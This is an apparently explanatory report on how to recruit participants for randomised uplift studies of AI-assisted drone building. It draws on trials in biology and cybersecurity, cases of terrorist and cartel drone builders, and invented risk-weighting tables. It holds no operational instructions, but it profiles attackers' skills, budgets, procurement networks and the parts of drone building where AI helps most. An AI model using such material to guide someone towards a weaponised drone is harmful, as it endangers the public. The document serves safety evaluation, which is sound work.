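# Choosing participants for uplift studies of AI-assisted drone building

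## What is an uplift study of drone building, and why does it matter who takes part?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much having access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give the AI system to one group, leave a second group with other resources such as web search, and set both groups the same task. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, in fields including biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, medicine and the social sciences. Seven of the studies were at least partly about how far AI could help someone who means to do harm.

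The same question now arises for drones. Small drones are cheap, shops sell their parts openly, and much of the difficulty in making one fly itself lies in the software, which AI systems write well. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that the company has already caught people misusing its Claude models for work on aerial drones. An uplift study of drone building would test whether people who could not build and program a drone without AI can do so with it.

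The result of an uplift study depends on who takes part. A research team could recruit novices, engineering students, professional robotics engineers, or hobbyists who build first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using live video from an onboard camera. The same AI could appear to help one of these groups a great deal and another not at all.

### From recruitment to a result

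*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an uplift trial in biology, tested whether large language models (LLMs, the technology behind AI chatbots) help beginners carry out laboratory procedures that together model the making of a virus.

The people of concern in an uplift study are threat actors, meaning people or groups who might use the skill to do harm. Researchers can't recruit threat actors through recruitment notices, so they recruit a proxy population to stand in for them. They also set eligibility limits, which are the least and the most skill a participant may have. Hong and colleagues enrolled 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone safety training and a four-hour course in using LLMs.

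The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Both arms could use ordinary websites. The AI arm could also use the leading models of the time, while the researchers blocked LLMs on the control arm's laptops and on the network. Random assignment makes the two arms alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. If participants had chosen their own arm, the keener or more able ones might have chosen the AI arm, and nobody could have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of their enthusiasm or ability.

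Both arms then worked on the same tasks in the same laboratory for eight weeks, without human guidance. Assessors who did not know each participant's arm judged every task against a set criterion. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control arm. The estimated uplift was therefore about −1.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

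Uplift can be negative, even though the word suggests a gain. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 20% slower, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recount in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

### An effect on particular people

Random assignment makes the two arms of a study resemble each other, but it doesn't make the participants resemble anyone outside the study. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, treats a single study's findings as evidence about a "specific configuration" and not about AI in general. Its template for stating results includes the population, task, AI access, effect size, comparison and period. For the biology trial, the result would read roughly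 as follows: among 153 mostly undergraduate novices, assignment to mid-2025 LLMs changed completion of the core laboratory sequence by an estimated −1.4 percentage points, compared with web access alone, over eight weeks. A trial of trained virologists would need its own estimate, even if they used the same LLMs.

In a cybersecurity trial, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people of differing skill a set of simulated hacking challenges, half of them with AI access and half without. On the easiest challenge, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Most of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance, so the trial suggests a difference between the groups but does not establish one. A single figure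 for "the uplift from AI" could be misleading because it would hide any such difference.

Besides background skill, participants differ in AI literacy, the skill of getting useful work from an AI system and spotting its errors. One interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might do much better after six months of learning to use it. Willingness to take part can also affect the result. When METR repeated its programming experiment, a growing number of developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. These developers were probably among those whom AI helps most, and Becker and colleagues think their absence made the measured benefit too small.

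### The skills that go into a drone

Drone building is several kinds of work, and the four groups differ in which of them they already know.

The physical work is choosing compatible parts and assembling them, which takes some knowledge of electronics and practised hands. The builder then configures the flight controller, the small onboard computer that keeps the aircraft stable and turns commands into motor speeds. Piloting is a separate skill, learned mostly through practice. The last kind of work is writing autonomy software, which lets the drone sense, decide and move without a pilot's continuous control. For example, Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a test in which a drone had to find and follow a person indoors. The company Andon Labs divided the software for this test into five parts: mapping, working out the drone's own position, planning a route, recognising the person, and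 following them.

The table lists what members of each cohort, or recruited group, usually bring. The entries are working expectations rather than measurements, and individuals will differ.

| Cohort | Parts and assembly | Flight controller set-up | Piloting | Autonomy software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | None | None | None, or casual flying of ready-made drones | None |
| Hobbyist FPV builders | Strong | Strong | Strong | Usually little |
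| Engineering students | Some general workshop and electronics skill | Little, unless from a course or club | Little | Some programming, rarely for robots |
| Professional robotics engineers | Good, though not always with small aircraft | Moderate to good | Varies | Strong |

A trial that required only a working hand-flown drone would therefore be routine for most hobbyists and a struggle for novices. Requiring autonomy software as well would make it hard for the hobbyists too, while the robotics engineers would be doing familiar work.

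AI is also unlikely to help equally with each kind of work. In Anthropic's simulated tests, its stronger models wrote working flight software for the easier settings with no human help. But GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* concludes that general-purpose AI systems still lack the capability and speed to match human drone operators at piloting. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026), an untrained reporter describes spending months on the hardware and a single day on programming, with help from chatbots and hired experts. This is one person's experience with no control arm, but it fits the common view that AI is better at code than at wiring.

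The biology trial is a reason for caution about that view. Its AI arm did best on cell culture, a hands-on task where 68.8% of participants succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without. Participants had more trouble using the models for molecular cloning, where they needed correct DNA sequences and reagents and the models often supplied wrong ones. A drone study therefore needs to measure whether AI helps with hardware, and the answer may differ between a novice who cannot name the parts and a hobbyist who has built ten aircraft.

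### How the starting point changes the gain

Even if AI helped every cohort equally, a study could, for arithmetical reasons, report very different uplift depending on whom it recruited.

Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a person with a 30% chance has odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Tripling those odds gives 1.29, which converts back to a chance of 1.29 / 2.29, or about 56%. In general, if *p* is the control success rate (the share of participants who complete the task without AI), the rate with AI is 3*p* / (1 + 2*p*).

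| Control success rate | Odds without AI | Odds with AI | Success rate with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.06 | about 6% | about 4 points |
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.29 | about 56% | about 26 points |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | about 96% | about 6 points |

With 50 people in each arm, the first row means one success in the control arm and about three in the AI arm, a gap that two lucky participants could create or erase. The middle row means 15 successes against 28, a difference that is easy to detect, and the last row means 45 against 48. The gain is largest, at nearly 27 percentage points, when a little over a third of people succeed without AI.

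The first row shows a floor effect. The task is so hard for these participants that almost everyone fails, with or without AI, which hides any difference between the arms. The last row shows a ceiling effect, where almost everyone succeeds and AI can add little. Both effects depend on how hard the task is for the cohort, so the same task can produce a floor effect in novices and a ceiling effect in professionals.

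Floor effects are common in practice. The main result of the biology trial is an example. Only nine of 153 people succeeded, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The cell culture task involved the same people and models, but 55.3% of the control group succeeded, and the success rate was 13.5 points higher with AI. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the hacking trial, nearly all participants in both arms failed the harder challenges, so those challenges could provide little evidence about AI's effect on either cohort.

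A study can still detect a large enough effect when participants rarely succeed without AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code at a computer. LLM access multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The same odds ratio would take a group that starts at 30% to about 64%, a gain of 34 points instead of 12.

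A small gain can matter for security even when very few novices succeed. Of 1,000 novices who attempt the task with a 2% baseline success rate, 20 would succeed without AI and about 58 with it. AI would nearly triple the number of people able to do the task, yet a study of ordinary size would probably find no clear effect. A null result from novices on a very hard task is therefore weak evidence of safety.

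The assumption that AI helps everyone equally is doubtful, because it may do more for people who know less. Aguirre and colleagues interpret their 18-point and 5-point gains as a possible sign of this. But the table shows that different success rates without AI can also produce such a gap, because people who already succeed most of the time have little room to improve. To tell the two explanations apart, a study has to report each cohort's success rate without AI as well as its gain.

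Researchers can avoid some of this by fitting the task to the participants. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), an eight-person experiment in programming a robot dog, used a task hard enough to fill a day but not so hard that the teams would make little progress. But the fit does not last, because AI improves. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking challenges that most novices and technical users failed in 2025, even with eight hours and the chatbots available that August. It reports that people with no cybersecurity expertise can now solve them with AI agents. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in their follow-up to the robot-dog experiment, also called *Project Fetch*, found that a newer model working alone was about 20 times faster on the tasks than the quickest human team. A task that almost nobody can do today, with or without AI, may separate the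 two groups sharply a year later, once the AI can do most of the work.

### The missing drone trial

As of December 2026, searches of preprints, news and the wider web have found no published randomised trial of AI-assisted drone building. An unpublished one may exist. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the researchers expected three never to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

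Several published works resemble uplift studies, but none compares people building drone systems with and without AI. Anthropic's simulated flight-software tests had models working alone, and the company says "we do not measure uplift directly". The drone test in Anthropic's *Project Pilot* also ran models alone and scored them against software that Andon Labs' staff had written with AI coding agents, so it has no group of people without AI. For *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robotics watched clips of an AI-based control system and compared it with other ways of controlling a drone, but did not build anything. The academic engineer behind *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) had AI write all the code for a drone control station, which shows that an expert can do this with AI but not how well the same expert would have done without it.

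Most of the evidence on whom to recruit therefore has to come from biology, cybersecurity, software and ground robots. The reasoning about floor and ceiling effects and random assignment applies to any task that people either complete or fail. But effect sizes from those fields are a poor guide to drone building because they depend on the particular tasks, models and people studied. The largest gap is the control success rate, meaning how often people complete a set drone task without AI. Nobody has published this rate for novices, hobbyists, students or engineers, so the 2%, 30% and 90% above are illustrations. A small pilot with each cohort, run without AI, would give first estimates.

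## Who has built drones for attacks, and what skills did they have?

To choose people who can stand in for threat actors, researchers need some idea of who those actors have been. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) uses open sources to count 1,122 incidents in which violent non-state groups attacked with armed drones, in countries including Mexico, Ecuador and Myanmar. *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones* (Chávez and Swed) reports that only groups with higher capacity used drones at first. From about 2013, better commercial drones allowed a much wider range of rebels, terrorists, cartels and criminal gangs to use them.

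Counts like these cover attacks or groups, so information about what a particular builder had studied or did for a living has to come from individual cases, and few of those are well documented.

### Lone builders

The clearest case is Mohamad Al-Bared, a 27-year-old doctoral student at the University of Birmingham. He built a prototype drone that he hoped could carry a bomb or a chemical weapon for the Islamic State, according to Guernsey Press' *PhD student who designed and built drone for IS jailed* (2023). He had a degree in mechanical and chemical engineering, according to UAS Vision's *PhD Student Jailed for Life for Building IS Kamikaze Drone*, and his doctoral work was on laser drilling. He began the drone in July 2022 and was arrested on 31 January 2023, so he spent at most seven months on it. He made parts on a 3D printer at home, according to Planet Radio's *Coventry man jailed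 for terror charge after building ISIS drone* (2023). He denied supporting the Islamic State and said the drone was for his own research, but a jury convicted him and a judge sentenced him to life with a minimum of 20 years.

Al-Bared was a trained engineer, but his known specialism was laser drilling, which doesn't involve setting up flight controllers. He probably taught himself much of what he needed to build the drone. He worked alone, though he was in touch with the Islamic State online and meant the drone for its use.

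Other plotters had much less training. In May 2026 a court in Arizona sentenced Marvin Jalo, who as a minor had planned to attack the crowd at a Pride parade with what he called a "bomb drone". *From Propaganda to Practice* (Peterson, 2026) places this case in a longer series of plots linked to the Islamic State. Plots in Hawaii in 2017 and Michigan in 2019 involved serving or former members of the US military, who wanted drones for surveillance. The later plotters in Barcelona, Paris and Arizona had less training, and Peterson sees them as part of a general shift towards younger and less experienced supporters.

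That trend rests on about nine plots, and Al-Bared's plot, which is one of them, goes against it. Planning to use a drone is also much easier than building one. Peterson concluded that the drone manuals Islamic State supporters now circulate lower the barrier to entry but are not enough by themselves to prepare a reader for an attack. Supporters seem to expect to teach themselves. Peterson describes a 2024 forum discussion in which they urged sympathisers in the West to learn drone skills, partly because they thought this was safer than learning to make explosives. One supporter shared textbooks on aerodynamics and programming.

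### Small cells

Prosecutors in two recent cases describe cells that each relied on one or two technical members. The available reports show no conviction in either case, so the details that follow are allegations.

In July 2026 a US grand jury indicted eight men over an alleged plot against UFC Freedom 250, a mixed martial arts event held at the White House on 14 June. The Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men* lists defendants aged 19 to 32 from six states, who allegedly used online chat groups to plan attacks. The alleged conspiracy began in May, at most about six weeks before the event. One defendant, William Falkner, 21, had experience making and flying drones, judging by messages described in the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*. Another, Jordan Rincker, 28, allegedly accepted a 3D printer to make drones. He told an investigator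 that he only wanted it to make crafts for sale, according to Michigan Public's *Authorities arrest 2 more suspects in planned attack on Trump's UFC show* (2026).

The alleged plan was ambitious for its budget. One member wanted five teams of three people, each team including a drone operator, and said the group should raise $1,300, according to an earlier Justice Department release. Falkner put the price at $200 to $300 per drone, according to ABC 17 News. At that price, $1,300 would have bought four to six drones and left almost nothing for the rest of the plan.

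It is unclear how far the group got. Falkner allegedly told the others that they had five drones, but Michigan Public reports that charging documents suggest the group was still trying to get the equipment. The trade news site DroneXL (2026) found no confirmed explosive drone in the first charging documents. The case may therefore be better evidence about the kind of people who want to attack with drones than about the kind who can.

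The other case is the car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, which killed 11 people. IANS's *Red Fort bomb blast case* reports that India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) has charged ten people, several of them doctors. The agency calls one of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, the group's "in-house engineer", according to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA* (May 2026). But Wani was a 20-year-old science undergraduate, according to Roul's *NIA Arrests Key 'Co-Conspirator' In Red Fort Blast*. One of the doctors allegedly gave him two drones and told him to increase their range and the weight they could carry. Wani's family denies any involvement, The Wire reports.

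Wani also allegedly used ChatGPT and YouTube, which the agency called a "democratisation of terror technology" (quoted in The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?*, 2026). The reports connect the chatbot with his research on rockets and explosives, but not with the drones. A chargesheet also can't show uplift, because nobody knows what Wani would have managed with only the video tutorials he also used. Such gaps are common because security agencies often don't release details of how plotters used AI, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (DW, July 2026).

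Less is public about a third cell. In October 2025 police in Antwerp arrested three men, born in 2001, 2002 and 2007, and later released one of them. Belga's *Three young men arrested in Antwerp over alleged terror plot targeting politicians* reports that investigators found a 3D printer, which they believe the suspects used to make parts for an attack. Camino Gonzalez's *Belgium PM was target of foiled jihadi attack plot* (2025) reports that prosecutors believed the group meant to use a drone carrying explosives, and that the Belgian prime minister was among the alleged targets. The suspects' ages fit Peterson's trend but are a poor guide to how skilled they were.

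### Organised groups

At the height of its drone programme in Iraq and Syria, in spring 2017, the Islamic State carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month (Rassler, 2018, *The Islamic State and Drones*). The engineering was simple. The group mostly bought ordinary quadcopters and made small changes to them. Rassler cites a description of one such change as something a "sophisticated high schooler" could put together.

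The programme stood out for its organisation. Two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, ran IT and electronics businesses in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain and used them as cover for buying equipment. On one day in March 2015, Sujan ordered the same batch of drone parts twelve times from one company, for more than $16,000 in total. Two months later he spent $18,000 on six motorised mounts for cameras and antennas. Rassler thinks these early purchases probably went into efforts to counter American drones, and that the network turned more to buying complete drones after Sujan's death in December 2015. The purchases that investigators have traced involved at least 16 companies in at least seven countries.

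Other people did the technical work, the flying and the administration. Rassler names a Tunisian drone developer and says the group sought advice online from engineers and scientists. The group's forms from 2015 included pre-flight and post-flight checklists and show that it was training pilots at least a year before its bombing campaign. The group also controlled cities with factories and workshops and spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment.

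In such an organisation, one person can find parts, another can assemble them and another can fly the drone, so no one needs to know how to do everything. Each may have fairly ordinary skill at their own job, and the group can replace someone who leaves. Al-Bared had to do all the building himself.

Criminal groups divide the work too. Mexico's Jalisco New Generation Cartel has a dedicated unit of drone operators, called *Operadores Droneros*, according to Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025). Such groups may soon find it easier to hire experienced people. Some soldiers who built and flew drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine may sell those skills after they leave the army, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

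### Engineers among violent Islamists

Al-Bared studied engineering, and engineers are unusually common among violent Islamists. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, the sociologists Gambetta and Hertog (2009) listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They found the education level of 284 members, of whom 196 had at least begun higher education. They knew what 178 of those 196 had studied, and for 78 (44%) it was engineering.

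In the countries for which Gambetta and Hertog had enrolment figures, about 18% of male students were studying engineering. The odds that a university-educated militant was an engineer were therefore about three and a half times the odds for male students in general. Missing records cannot explain the whole excess. Even if nobody with a missing record had studied engineering, engineers would still make up 19% of the 404 militants, compared with about 3.5% of working men in those countries.

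The typical plotter in Gambetta and Hertog's Western sample, by contrast, was probably not a graduate, although engineers were common among the few who were. The sample contains 265 people whom the authorities had connected with attacks or plots in the West, mostly in the years up to 2006. Gambetta and Hertog found educational records for only 54 of them. Of those 54, 33 had been to university, and 13 of the 22 whose subject was known were engineers, which is 59% of a very small number. Gambetta and Hertog suspect that most of the people without records had no higher education, partly because all 38 of those whose jobs they could trace did non-professional work.

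The reasons engineers join violent groups are disputed. Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that the groups recruit them for their technical skills. A few specialists usually made a group's bombs, and many engineers in Hamas held management posts unrelated to technology. But Gambetta and Hertog's article also includes some evidence to the contrary. According to a British intelligence dossier it quotes, extremist recruiters on campuses targeted people with engineering and IT degrees. Gambetta and Hertog suggest that these recruiters were looking for a type of personality.

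They favour a combination of two causes. The first is that many engineers in the Middle East had worked hard for a prestigious degree and then could not find the career they expected from it. Saudi Arabia supports this account, because engineers there had good job prospects and only two of the 20 Saudi militants whose subject of study was known were engineers. The other proposed cause is a mindset that values order and clear answers. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46% of male engineers were both religious and politically conservative, the highest share of any field. But a later survey of 16 mostly Western countries found engineers no more religious than other graduates, although they combined religion with right-wing views somewhat more often than would be expected by chance.

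In a review of Gambetta and Hertog's later book, Cherif (2016) objects that thwarted ambition explains Western radicals poorly. Gambetta and Hertog largely accept this and explain the Western cases by mindset alone. The Western part of their theory therefore depends on 13 engineers and on surveys of people who were not militants.

The finding makes it more plausible that a violent Islamist group would include an engineer. It does not show that the engineer would know anything about drones, since the category covers every branch of engineering. It also may not apply to other movements. Gambetta and Hertog found almost no engineers in left-wing militant groups outside the Muslim world, and the eight men indicted in the White House case came from yet another milieu.

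### Who is missing from the record

Court records describe people the police caught, and careless or unskilled people may be easier to catch. The White House investigation began when the parents of a 19-year-old defendant told police about his weapons purchases and online activity. A skilled builder who worked quietly might never have been noticed.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people are trying to build drones for attacks and half of them are skilled. If the police catch 80% of the unskilled builders and 40% of the skilled ones, they will arrest 40 unskilled and 20 skilled people. Skilled builders would then make up a third of the court cases, although they are half of all builders. If they are also more likely to succeed, the court cases would understate their share of the danger even more.

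The bias may sometimes run the other way, towards skilled people. Someone who builds a drone has the drone, tools and printed parts at home for the police to find, as Al-Bared did. LBC's *'Very dangerous and very clever' UK student built kamikaze drone* (2023) shows that capable people do get caught. Journalists may also be more likely to mention an engineering doctorate than an unfinished school education.

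For organised groups, the clearest sign that some of the people involved remain unidentified comes from the Islamic State's suppliers. Investigators traced nine captured drones to seven retailers, while court evidence showed that the brothers Sujan and Sobuj had bought equipment from nine other retailers. Rassler notes that the brothers may have changed suppliers or bought some of the captured drones later, but he thinks the group probably had other buying networks that nobody has identified.

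The Islamic State's programme peaked five years before the release of ChatGPT, and Al-Bared had already been at work for four months when ChatGPT came out. These cases therefore show who was willing and able to build a drone with little or no help from AI. Capable AI could bring in people who would once have given up, or let a cell do without its only technical member. It might instead mainly help people like Al-Bared work faster. We cannot tell from past cases which of these is happening.

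The known cases provide even less evidence about drones that fly themselves. The Islamic State trained pilots, the Jalisco cartel has operators, and the alleged White House plan called for five. The cases mostly show who buys, assembles and flies drones, and provide hardly any evidence about who would write autonomy software.

The table groups the cases by type of actor. Each row is based on only a few cases, and the entries for small cells depend largely on unproven allegations.

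| Actor type | Typical skill | Team size | Resources | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone builder with technical training | University engineering, but not necessarily in drones; probably self-taught in the rest | One, sometimes with online contacts | A home workshop and a 3D printer | Up to seven months for one prototype |
| Lone plotter without technical training | Little or none | One | Commercial drones and online manuals | Unclear |
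| Small cell | One or two members with some technical experience; little sign of it in the others | About three to ten | Budgets as low as about $1,300; a 3D printer or a few commercial drones | From a few weeks to more than a year |
| Organised group | Separate developers, buyers and trained pilots; mostly simple engineering | Many people in specialised roles; no reliable count | Thousands of dollars a month, front companies, foreign suppliers and workshops | A year or more of preparation, then continuous operation |

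## Which participants best stand in for a realistic threat actor?

The known and alleged drone builders range from untrained plotters to a doctoral engineer and armed groups with their own drone units, so no single kind of volunteer could resemble them all. Some researchers would recruit people with little training, because AI might enable them to do harm they couldn't do before. Others prefer skilled people or teams, who are more likely to finish and could do more damage. A study could also recruit several cohorts and weight each result by how much that kind of person adds to the danger.

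### The case for people with slight training

AI companies publish safety frameworks, policies that set out how dangerous a model may become before they restrict it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these frameworks (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Amazon's refers to a "non-subject matter expert" and OpenAI's to "novice actors". A company applying such a policy needs to know whether its model lets people do something they couldn't do before, so results from professionals who could already do the task would not help it decide.

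Participants with slight training may also be a better choice than those with none. In a review of AI and biological risk, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The same could be true of drones, since someone who has soldered a circuit may be better able to describe a wiring fault to a chatbot than someone who cannot name the parts.

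Less skilled participants are also a better choice because there are far more people like them. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that one person in a million would kill on a mass scale if given the chance. At that rate, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. A would-be killer with a PhD would have to be 1,500 times as dangerous as one from the general population for the two groups to pose the same danger. The comparison assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to do harm.

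### The case for skilled people and teams

The post itself takes the opposite side, arguing that experts will get useful help from a new model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. If so, a company that tests only novices would discover the danger late. The post also points out that some past attackers were well trained. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

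Groups strengthen this case because their members can pool skills and equipment. Chan and colleagues expect states and similarly well-resourced groups to gain less from AI in relative terms, because they can already do a lot. But even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

Experts may not always gain first. METR found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and Aguirre and colleagues found tentative evidence in their hacking trial that novices gained more. Both results depend on the models available at the time. The ceiling effect is a more lasting problem, because a study that counts only finished drones would miss any gain in speed or quality among experts who can already finish one without AI.

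### Amazon's eligibility limits

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, chose people with slight training and defined it precisely for each field. In chemistry and biology, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant subject. At most, they could be partway through an undergraduate major or minor in the field, or have equivalent experience from work or a hobby. The limits for radiological work were similar. For nuclear work, the maximum was two courses in nuclear science. There was no minimum, because introductory courses teach little that is relevant to the threat the researchers had in mind.

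The argument for excluding people with no training is that they could not turn a model's instructions into action and would face so many other obstacles that the model would add little risk.

Both reasons are plausible, but they are assumptions about what an uplift study is meant to measure. Participants in Amazon's study wrote plans and did no physical work, so the study could not show who would be able to act on a model's advice. The assumptions may also go out of date. According to RAND, AI agents already let people without expertise solve some hacking challenges. Even a small gain per untrained person could add up, because there are so many of them.

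In a randomised trial, including well-trained people probably would not inflate the measured uplift, because random assignment puts them in both arms, where their existing ability raises both success rates. This weakens one of the two arguments against including them, which is that they can already do the task, so their existing ability would be mixed with the effect of AI.

Suppose that AI raises success from 10% to 30% among people with slight training, and from 90% to 95% among experts. A trial of the first group alone would show an uplift of 20 percentage points. If experts made up half of each arm, the success rates would be 50% and 62.5%, and the uplift would fall to 12.5 points. Including experts would raise the average uplift only if AI helped them more than it helped the others, and the increase would then reflect a real effect of AI.

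The worry is more justified for two of Amazon's supporting measures, which have no control group: the share of AI-assisted plans that reviewers rate as expert-level, and the average chance of success that reviewers give those plans. Expert participants would raise both figures even if the AI didn't help them.

The stronger argument for excluding experts is that most safety frameworks are concerned with people whom a model newly enables, and experts already have the skills. This is a good reason for a company to exclude them from a trial that will decide whether it releases a model, but it doesn't show that experts add little to the danger.

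Nobody appears to have published comparable limits for drone building. The ones below are an original proposal, which no study has tested.

| Task | Least experience | Most experience |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble a drone and fly it by hand | One completed course or hobby project in electronics or model-making | Has never built a drone from parts or set up a flight controller |
| Write autonomy software for a ready-built drone | One programming course, or one working program of their own | Has never written software that controls a moving robot |
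| Do both | Meets either minimum | Stays within both maximums |

Unlike Amazon's limits, these vary by task and don't depend on academic degrees. Al-Bared might have qualified for all three tasks before he began his project, but a ceiling based on education would have excluded him. A hobbyist who has built ten FPV drones would be overqualified for assembly but could still take part in the software task. Researchers could still study people outside the limits by recruiting them as separate cohorts.

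### Weighting several cohorts

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, warns that uplift could depend on many user characteristics in ways researchers don't yet fully understand. This is a reason to recruit more than one cohort. An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each user group and level of expertise.

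Separate results still leave the problem of deciding how much each should count. A simple formula is:

added risk = Σ (number of people) × (chance of trying) × (uplift in success probability) × (harm if successful)

The formula multiplies the four factors for each type of actor and adds up the results (Σ). Uplift has to be in percentage points, because tripling the chance of success from 1% to 3% adds far fewer successes than tripling it from 20% to 60%. The formula follows standard practice in risk analysis. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build their models from much the same factors: the number of actors, how often each one attempts an attack, the probability of success and the damage.

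All the numbers in the next table are invented. One unit of harm is the harm from a typical success by a novice.

| Actor type | People | Chance of trying in a year | Expected attempts | Uplift | Harm per success | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000,000 | 1 in a million | 10 | 4 points | 1 | 0.40 |
| Engineering students | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 30 points | 1 | 0.30 |
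| Hobbyist FPV builders | 500,000 | 1 in a million | 0.5 | 20 points | 2 | 0.20 |
| Robotics engineers | 100,000 | 2 in a million | 0.2 | 5 points | 5 | 0.05 |

Engineering students have by far the largest uplift, but novices contribute the most risk. Novices have the smallest uplift of the four groups, but there are ten times as many novices as engineering students. A research team that looked only at uplift would conclude that novices matter least.

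If the chance of a robotics engineer trying were 20 in a million instead of 2, expected attempts by engineers would rise from 0.2 to 2, and their added risk from 0.05 to 0.50. They would move from last place to first, even with the same AI and the same trial results.

A tenfold error of this kind is quite possible. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applied a similar model to biological attacks by lone actors. The central estimate was that 0.3 in a million people with PhDs in laboratory biology would try in a given year, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 3. No uplift trial can narrow that range, because trials don't measure how many people want to carry out an attack.

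Righetti's estimates also help explain why the two sides disagree about whom to recruit. Without help from AI, PhDs account for most of the danger, even though they are the smallest group. They have an estimated 0.35% chance of producing an attack in a year, compared with 0.1% for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and 0.05% for everyone else.

In Righetti's scenario, a future AI that coaches people through laboratory work raises the share of PhDs who could do the work from 20% to 40%, and the share of bachelor's graduates from 1% to 11%. Righetti counts about 150,000 PhDs and 20 million graduates, so the AI would newly enable about 30,000 PhDs and 2 million graduates. Even if each PhD is ten times as likely to try, as Righetti estimates, the newly capable graduates would account for more than six times as many expected attempts as the newly capable PhDs. People with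 less training can therefore account for most of the risk that AI adds, even when skilled people account for most of the existing risk.

The formula leaves out the possibility that AI changes more than the probability of success. In the same scenario, Righetti doubles the chance that bachelor's graduates will try. In cybersecurity, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack and found that all four factors contributed to the increase in risk. They found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped low-level or high-level attackers more. The experts they consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

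The same caution should apply to any ranking of drone builders. Recruiting several cohorts is still the best approach if the budget allows, mainly because it keeps measurements apart from guesses. If a study reports each cohort's uplift separately, a government agency with better information about intent can weight the cohorts itself.

### How volunteers differ from attackers

Even a well-chosen cohort includes only people who agreed to be studied. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 practitioners in July and August 2025 for the interviews described earlier about uplift studies, and 16 agreed. They found people through published studies and then through recommendations from interviewees. Fourteen of the 16 worked at US institutions. Only one worked at an AI company, so the findings may miss problems that companies encounter in their unpublished trials.

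Interviewees described recruitment as a central limit on how far results apply outside a study. The students, professionals and subject experts who stand in for attackers differ from them systematically in motives, incentives and constraints. The interviews do not show how much this distorts measured uplift, or in which direction. For drone building, researchers have to work out the likely direction for each difference, and most of the differences could either raise or lower measured uplift.

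The most obvious difference between volunteers and real threat actors is motive. Volunteers paid by the hour have little reason to keep working on a drone that won't fly. If they give up early in both arms, a floor effect will hide any uplift. But the trial could also overstate uplift if AI makes the work easy enough for half-hearted volunteers to continue, since a determined attacker might have continued without it. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* suggests offering a bonus for finishing. However, according to Paskov and colleagues, strong incentives may tempt the control arm to use AI secretly, which would make the measured uplift too small.

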